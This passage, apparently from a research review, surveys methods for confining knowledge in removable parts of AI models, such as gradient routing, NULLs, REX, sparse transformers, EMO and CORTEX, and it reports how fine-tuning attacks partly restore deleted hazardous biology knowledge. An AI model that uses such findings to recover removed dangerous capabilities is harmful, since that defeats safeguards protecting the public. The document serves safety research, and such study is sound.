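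The ratio can fall even as the model without its module learns more, because the ordinary model used for comparison improves too. Suppose a small model's loss on virology is 3.0 without its module and 2.9 with it, while a large model's is 2.5 without and 2.2 with. Deleting the module raises the large model's loss by 0.3 and the small model's by only 0.1, but the large model without its module still predicts virology better than the small model with one. Roland and colleagues confirm that larger models remain better, in absolute terms, at the removed capabilities.

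The larger models also recovered less when fine-tuned on the removed domains. This may be partly because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the training data grew about a hundredfold.

It is also unclear whether the modules would stay separate during the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and the researchers leave open how to ensure this. They describe the work as preliminary. Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not used the method in its production models as of July 2026.

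### Removing one article out of six million

GRAM needs a separate group of neurons for each category, so it can't cover millions of individual texts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) uses overlapping groups instead. Each MLP block of its 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles activates its own random set of 100 neurons from the pool, which a formula determines from the article's title. Two articles have only 1.25 of these neurons in common on average (100 × 100/8,000), although each neuron is used for about 75,000 articles. The titles work rather like the keys that let Cheung and colleagues store fifty tasks in one set of weights.

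This method, called NULLs, trains the shared neurons on every article without blocking any gradients. When a fact appears in only one article, updates from the other articles keep disturbing what the shared neurons learn about it. That article's own neurons face much less interference, so they learn the fact first, and little error remains to train the shared neurons on it.

To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues replaced its neurons with those of the most similar other article. The model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere. Two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

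NULLs seems better suited to copyright and privacy than to dangerous capabilities. If fifty articles describe a dangerous technique, the shared neurons will tend to learn it, because the method puts knowledge common to many sources there. To prevent this, developers would have to treat all fifty articles as a single source from the start.

*Learn to be Unlearned* groups the training texts by meaning automatically, so developers don't have to choose categories by hand. It divides the weights into blocks and trains a small router that determines which block learns most from each group. Every prediction uses all the blocks. To remove a text, developers apply an existing unlearning method only to the relevant block. On two standard benchmarks, this damaged the rest of the model less than ordinary unlearning did, but it removed the texts' influence only about as well.

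### Moving knowledge in a finished model

If a danger becomes apparent only after training, the model has no module for it, and retraining a large model is very expensive. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents REX, a method meant to move hazardous knowledge in existing mixture-of-experts models into new experts that can be deleted. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, which start as copies of the experts that the model uses much more on hazardous texts than on general ones. In further training, hazardous texts change only the new experts and general texts change only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The developers then delete the new experts and use RMU to suppress any hazardous knowledge that remains.

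The table shows how a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would get 25%. The fine-tuning used general instructions and left out life-science material.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deleting the experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
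| REX, fine-tuned with the experts attached, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Deleting the new experts without using RMU left accuracy at 62.9%, so about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing was still in the old weights. This supports the idea that it is easier to control where a model learns something than to move that knowledge later.

The best result, 42.8%, requires keeping the hazardous experts attached during fine-tuning, which only the developers can do. Somebody who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without them, and that brought accuracy back to 63% even when the training data included no life science. REX therefore protects better against the developers' own later training than against an attacker. The experts still held much of the hazardous knowledge after instruction tuning, which offers some hope that modules can survive it.

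The model's score on the general exam MMLU also fell as a side effect, from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, with most of the loss in biology and health.

### The gun and the sand

Sending a whole text or image to one module is crude, because harmful examples also contain useful information. A photograph of a rifle on sand can teach an image generator about light and shadow. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) splits each image's caption in two to preserve such knowledge. For the rifle photograph, "an assault rifle" goes to a removable unsafe branch of the network's attention layers, and "a dark object resting on sand" goes to a shared branch. A third branch learns the identities of safe objects.

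A small demonstration treated the digits 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and only the unsafe digits appeared in thick strokes in the training data. Without its unsafe branch, the model could draw thick versions of the safe digits, which it had not been trained on, but it could not draw the unsafe digits.

The researchers then trained models on about a million images, treating dogs and related animals as safe and everything else as unsafe. With the safe branch attached, one model generated the requested safe animal 91% of the time and the requested unsafe object almost never. With the unsafe branch attached, it generated the unsafe object 62% of the time and the safe animal almost never. The training was designed to produce this double dissociation. When a prompt described an unsafe object without naming it, the model with the safe branch generated the object 6.2% of the time, compared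 with 40.2% for an ordinary model.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues also tested a design similar to GRAM that has a detachable MLP but doesn't split captions. They conclude that it isolates unsafe knowledge poorly, but it drew the requested unsafe object only 1% of the time. It fell short mainly on safe images, where its accuracy was 85% instead of 91%.

On a larger and more varied collection, the researchers restricted eleven categories, including weapons and copyrighted characters. An ordinary model drew the restricted content in 29.1% of attempts, a model trained only on safe images in 0.1%, and the model with its unsafe branch removed in 1.6%. The three models scored 84.2, 79.3 and 82.3, respectively, on a benchmark of image quality. Splitting captions thus recovered more than half of the quality lost by training only on safe images, though the model drew restricted content slightly more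 often. A virology paper seems harder to split, since the dangerous details and the useful biology may be in the same sentence.

### Knowledge that a model can work out

A model that has lost the only article stating a fact can sometimes infer the fact from other articles. For example, if several articles place a certain bridge in the centre of Budapest, the model can still name the Danube as the river it crosses. Ghosal and colleagues found many facts of this kind, which remained predictable both after the article's neurons were switched off and in a model retrained without the article. The removal therefore achieved the goal of matching a model that never saw the article, but not the goal of making sure that nobody can get the answer.

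Cloud and colleagues raise the same problem for dangerous skills, since general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. They argue that gradient routing could remove a narrower set of skills than filtering can, but concede that removing some skills may unavoidably harm related abilities.

A module can hold details that general texts don't teach, such as the exact steps of a laboratory protocol, but not every conclusion a model could reach by combining textbook knowledge with good reasoning. Blocking those conclusions would mean removing some of the knowledge or reasoning ability that harmless users also need. The problem probably grows as models get better at reasoning. The scaling results don't settle this, because a larger model's lower loss on virology papers may come partly from better general language skills.

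Shilov and colleagues expect a model to remain vulnerable after its module is removed, because someone can put the dangerous information in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data have the same weakness. A model that can search the web might find the information itself.

The SGTM and GRAM studies measured how well models predict text, so neither method has been directly tested for reconstruction. A direct test could compare problems that depend on details found only in the removed texts with problems that an expert could solve from general textbooks. If deleting the module stopped models from solving the first set, but larger models solved more and more of the second, developers would have to restrict increasing amounts of general knowledge to keep models from having the capability.

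## Can a whole network be trained into separate parts without losing capability?

Gradient routing works only for capabilities that developers name in advance. Other methods are meant to separate the whole network without a list of dangerous subjects, by limiting its connections, keeping groups of neurons apart, or sending different documents to different experts. If these methods worked, researchers could look for the relevant part after discovering an unforeseen danger.

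Training a network into separate parts usually loses some capability. Researchers measure the loss by comparing the separated network with an ordinary one, looking either at how much worse it performs at the same size or at how much more computation it needs to perform equally well.

### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers in which each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

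After the usual update to all the weights, the method sets all but the largest in magnitude in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight is still included in the next update, so it can return if it becomes larger than one of the weights that were kept. Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and may keep two of them. If an update changes them to 0.9, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the second connection is removed and the fourth replaces it. Training starts with all the weights and tightens the limit gradually, usually over the first half of the run. Unlike weight decay, this limit restricts the number of connections, much like the penalty per connection that made evolved networks modular.

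The models learned to predict Python code. To find circuits in them, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks that each require choosing between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask over the model's smallest units: neurons, individual channels inside attention heads, and the points where a block reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. The mask deletes a unit by fixing it at its average value. They trained it to find the smallest circuit that keeps the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

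Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on its task. But small circuits aren't necessarily separate, because two of them can share their most important neuron. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are often still spread over several units that also have other functions, especially in more complex tasks.

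### How a model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it makes a mark of the same type more likely. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit, so the parts are fairly but not completely isolated.

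A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the full, unpruned model did, as did dense models of similar ability. The unpruned model also closed a flat list with two brackets when the researchers put extra opening brackets in a comment before it.

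### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. This is partly due to hardware. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the units that can handle scattered numbers. The training method also wastes computation, because it calculates updates for every weight before discarding most of them, and it leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

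Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its predictions better and its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models will probably never reach the frontier.

So they also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them in both directions at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, which changed the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

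### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

In 2026, a researcher replicated the work using models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that they did not describe what the full model was doing.

One test used a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. Pruning had apparently built a procedure out of the model's parts by choosing what to delete.

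Some units also changed roles. One responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name instead spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. The circuit still worked because the remaining units carried almost no signal from other words.

The replication also tested how the circuits generalise. In sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the correct next word is "him", for Leo. Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model did not rely on this shortcut, since it also gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names were of the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that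 almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

Transformers also rescale the residual stream before producing an output, which can make a circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose 50 units each add 1 to the score of the right answer. A circuit with only five of them adds 5, but the pruned model's other activations are also smaller, so the rescaling can magnify that 5 until the model again gives the right answer a high probability. When the replication fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

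These findings don't fully apply to the original circuits. The replication deleted units by setting them to zero, which made its circuits smaller, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The replicator later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, though a circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 units. But Gao and colleagues searched hard for small circuits, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, which made them more likely to find a lucky combination of deletions.

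Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits are not fully faithful. In early tests, the circuits did much worse when the supposedly irrelevant units took values from other texts instead of their averages. They argued that using averages is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into an unusual state should usually hurt its performance. That is true of arbitrary deletions, but less so when a search picks the deletions that improve performance. Their stronger evidence is the bracket circuit, which let them correctly predict mistakes by the full model.

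A researcher working on parameter decomposition replied to the replication, saying they had seen the same problem there. They suggested fixing it by deleting random subsets of the unimportant units, or subsets chosen to do damage, as VPD does. The replicator blamed the pruning method and drew no conclusion about sparse training itself.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found further problems in a sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small. For two of the four tasks they tested, including indirect object identification, deleting the circuit barely reduced performance or even improved it. But only about 68% of this model's weights were zero, and the researchers ranked its units by attribution instead of training a mask, so this is weak evidence about the much sparser models.

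The paper's main proposal is to make an existing model sparse after training. The method replaces each weight matrix W with a product AB, where A and B contain mostly zeros, and then fine-tunes the remaining values. Applied to GPT-2 Small, this gave a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the sparse model trained from scratch, and used 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion. The smaller figure excludes the data originally used to train GPT-2, so the real saving is smaller than it looks. Deleting circuits harmed performance on all four tasks, so compact circuits may not require sparse training from scratch. But the parts this method finds still interact when their signals pass through an MLP block's nonlinear function.

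### One weight at a time

If pruning is the problem, researchers can instead change one weight and leave the rest of the model intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a weight matters across all the text a model was trained on.

They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They scored each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies:

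recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

L_full is the intact model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies. If these are 2.3400, 2.3404 and 2.3401, the recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0004 = 0.75, the lowest passing score. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply must recover no more than 0.25, and the rule may cover at most half of all tokens, which excludes rules that pass only by being vague. The rule for "import" and "from" recovered 100% of one weight's effect, and restoring that weight everywhere else recovered nothing.

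The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column shows the results of the strictest test, which requires a rule to hold reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
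| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes more weights interpretable, though most of the nonzero weights still fail the tests for interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models can be explained, but their count includes the 98% to 99% that are zero. The sparse and dense models also differ partly because many weights in the sparse models have a noticeable effect by themselves, while few in the dense models do. About a quarter of the weights with a noticeable effect in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

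The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. That is still useful to someone who wants to edit the network without side effects, because deleting a weight that matters only after "import" shouldn't affect how the network handles other text. But the rules use only a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't capture conditions such as "the speaker is lying", which an overseer would care about most.

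### Penalising connections between clusters

Limiting the total number of connections doesn't determine where they go. A more direct approach is to divide each layer into groups of neurons and penalise the connections between groups. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) proposed an early version, which places neurons at points in space and penalises each connection by its length times its strength. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler measure:

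C = (sum of W_ij² for i and j in the same cluster) / (sum of all W_ij²)

Here W_ij is the weight between neurons i and j. If the two weights within clusters are 3 and 2 and the two between clusters are both 1, C is 13/15, or about 0.87. C is 1 when the clusters are completely separate, and about 1/k when random weights are split into k equal clusters. When the researchers used a standard algorithm to divide an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, C was about 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

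They then trained networks to minimise the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets the weight given to separation. They divided each layer into four equal clusters in advance, without assigning tasks to them. A one-layer transformer solved modular addition completely even when every part of it was fully clustered. An image classifier stayed above 95% accuracy on every class, and its circuits became smaller.

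The clusters were no more specialised by task than the same groups of neurons in ordinary networks. In the clustered image classifier, one cluster was necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks, but the ordinary classifier showed similar specialisation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster could rarely answer correctly alone, with or without the penalty. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry problems showed hardly any specialisation, and the clustered version performed worse than the ordinary one. These results are less encouraging than the title of a precursor paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), which Golechha withdrew in July 2025.

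One likely reason is that the penalty applies to each matrix separately, so signals that stay apart in one MLP block can mix in the attention heads that follow. The penalty also doesn't reward giving different clusters different tasks, so four isolated clusters could each contribute a partial answer to every problem, as the frequencies do in networks trained on modular addition.

### Experts that follow subjects

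Mixture-of-experts models already have separate parts, but these rarely correspond to subjects. The router chooses experts for each token separately, and the experts come to specialise in kinds of words, such as prepositions, names or definite articles. Documents on every subject contain these kinds of words, so every document uses most of the experts. Training also commonly includes a penalty for uneven use, to keep all the experts in use. If unevenness is measured over only a few documents at a time, the penalty pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts.

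In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed how the router chooses experts. For each training document, the router averages its scores for the experts over all the tokens and selects a pool of experts, and every token must then choose from that pool. In a model with 128 experts, for example, a document might get a pool of 32, from which each token uses eight. Since most documents are about one subject, experts that work on the same subject end up in the same pools, although nobody labels the subjects. The size of the pool varies at random, so the model learns to work with different numbers of experts. Training also balances the use of experts over many documents at once, so it no longer pushes the tokens of each document to spread across many experts.

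The researchers trained an EMO model and an ordinary model with the same design on one trillion tokens. Each had 14 billion parameters, about one billion of them active at a time. The table shows their scores, and then how much their accuracy on subject exams drops when only the experts most relevant to the subject are kept.

| | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
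| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Drop with 25% of experts kept | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| Drop with 12.5% of experts kept | about 15 points | about 3 points |

Wang and colleagues describe the full models as equally good, but EMO scored lower on four of the five sets of tests, by about one point on average across all five. That loss is small compared with the difference in the last two rows. A subset of 32 experts also matched or beat a 32-expert model trained from scratch. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health, news and American politics.

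The experiment shows that a few experts are enough for a subject, but, as with Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic network, that doesn't mean they can be removed cleanly. Wang and colleagues also suggest removing experts, for example switching off biomedical ones for some users, but they did not test this. EMO has one expert that is active on every token, and its attention layers also learn from every document. Biomedical knowledge could survive in those shared parts because EMO has no rule like gradient routing's to keep it out.

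In a preliminary experiment that came closer to testing maintenance, researchers fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the subset had by itself.

### Fixed streams and learned modules

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* and *CORTEX* keep much more of the ordinary transformer. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* restricts where each component may write, and *CORTEX* controls which data trains each group of weights.

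*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into two vectors that add up to the usual one. Attention heads write only to the first, which starts as the token's embedding, and MLP blocks write only to the second. The design also limits how heads exchange information. In the recommended version, a single number for each pair of heads controls how much one passes to the other, so six heads need 36 numbers instead of the roughly 266,000 in a full matrix.

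In models with up to 29 million parameters, this restriction raised the loss by 2.5%. Isolating the heads completely, in both the attention layers and the MLP blocks, raised it by about 8%. But the baseline for these figures already had two streams, and in a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3%. The recommended design therefore probably raises the loss by closer to 6% in total.

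Deleting the attention stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and deleting the MLP stream raised it by 9.5%. Kerce and Fox take this as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. The result shows that the model needs both streams, but a test on only one task can't show a double dissociation, in which each deletion impairs a different ability. The streams separate kinds of component rather than skills, so they give a developer no obvious way to remove the model's knowledge of a subject. They might still make it easier to trace where a piece of information came from.

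*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) separates subjects, but requires a label for the subject of every training example. This makes the method closer to gradient routing, except that developers don't decide in advance which weights each subject will use. CORTEX divides the weights into groups, such as those of one attention head or a block of MLP neurons, and splits each group's membership between a common module and one module per subject. If different subjects push a group's weights in similar directions during training, the group's share in the common module grows. If one subject pushes much harder than the others and in a different direction, the group's share in that subject's module grows.

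These shares then determine how much each subject can change the group. The update from subject k has strength

π_k (s_0 + s_k)

where π_k is the proportion of the training data on that subject, s_0 is the group's common share and s_k is its share in the subject's module. Suppose a group has a common share of 0.1, a share of 0.8 for law, and 0.05 each for code and medicine. Legal texts then change it at 90% of their usual strength, and the other two at 15%. So the separation is gradual, and every subject still changes every group a little. The whole network also stays active on every text, so the rest of the model never practises working without a module, as it does under SGTM.

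Meng and colleagues tested CORTEX on a 160-million-parameter model and on versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters. On six artificial tasks, such as copying, reversing and adding, they report better accuracy than several alternatives, including an ordinary dense model and a mixture of experts. They also report competitive results on real subjects. If that holds up, giving each subject some weights of its own can help a model by reducing interference. But better accuracy doesn't imply that a module can be cleanly removed, and copying and adding are much easier to tell apart than harmless and dangerous biology.

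### Comparing the prices

| Method | Largest model | What it separates | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Small circuits within the network | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Cluster penalty | About 1 billion parameters | Groups of neurons, but not tasks | None on modular addition; worse results on chemistry |
| EMO | 14 billion parameters | Subjects, between experts | About 1 point on average |
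| Dual-stream transformer | 29 million parameters | Attention and MLP outputs, and heads | Roughly 6% higher loss |
| CORTEX | 32 billion parameters | Labelled subjects, between groups of weights | Labels for all the data; no overall loss of accuracy reported |

These penalties are in different units, but the compute ratio used for GRAM allows a rough comparison. If loss again fell with the tenth root of training time, a 6% higher loss would mean a ratio of about 0.55. GRAM's own ratio for general text was about 0.95, and sparse weights would have a ratio between 0.001 and 0.01. Sparse weights have the lowest ratio but give the finest parts. Researchers can read a sparse model neuron by neuron on simple tasks, whereas an EMO expert is still an ordinary dense block whose inner workings nobody has explained.

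The studies mostly tested interpretability or efficiency. None tested a monitor, and none removed a dangerous capability and then ran a relearning test. Yan and colleagues made one small edit, using a part found by their decomposition to make GPT-2 favour "down" over "left" as the opposite of "up". On seven unrelated prompts, the edit disturbed the model less than a LoRA adapter with a similar effect did. Gao and colleagues came closest to testing oversight when they used a circuit to predict the full model's mistakes, since an overseer would want to know in advance when a model will fail.

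Gao and colleagues also suggest reducing the compute needed by training a sparse counterpart of a large model only on the behaviour that matters, such as deception or refusal. So far, they have tried the bridges only on punctuation in Python.
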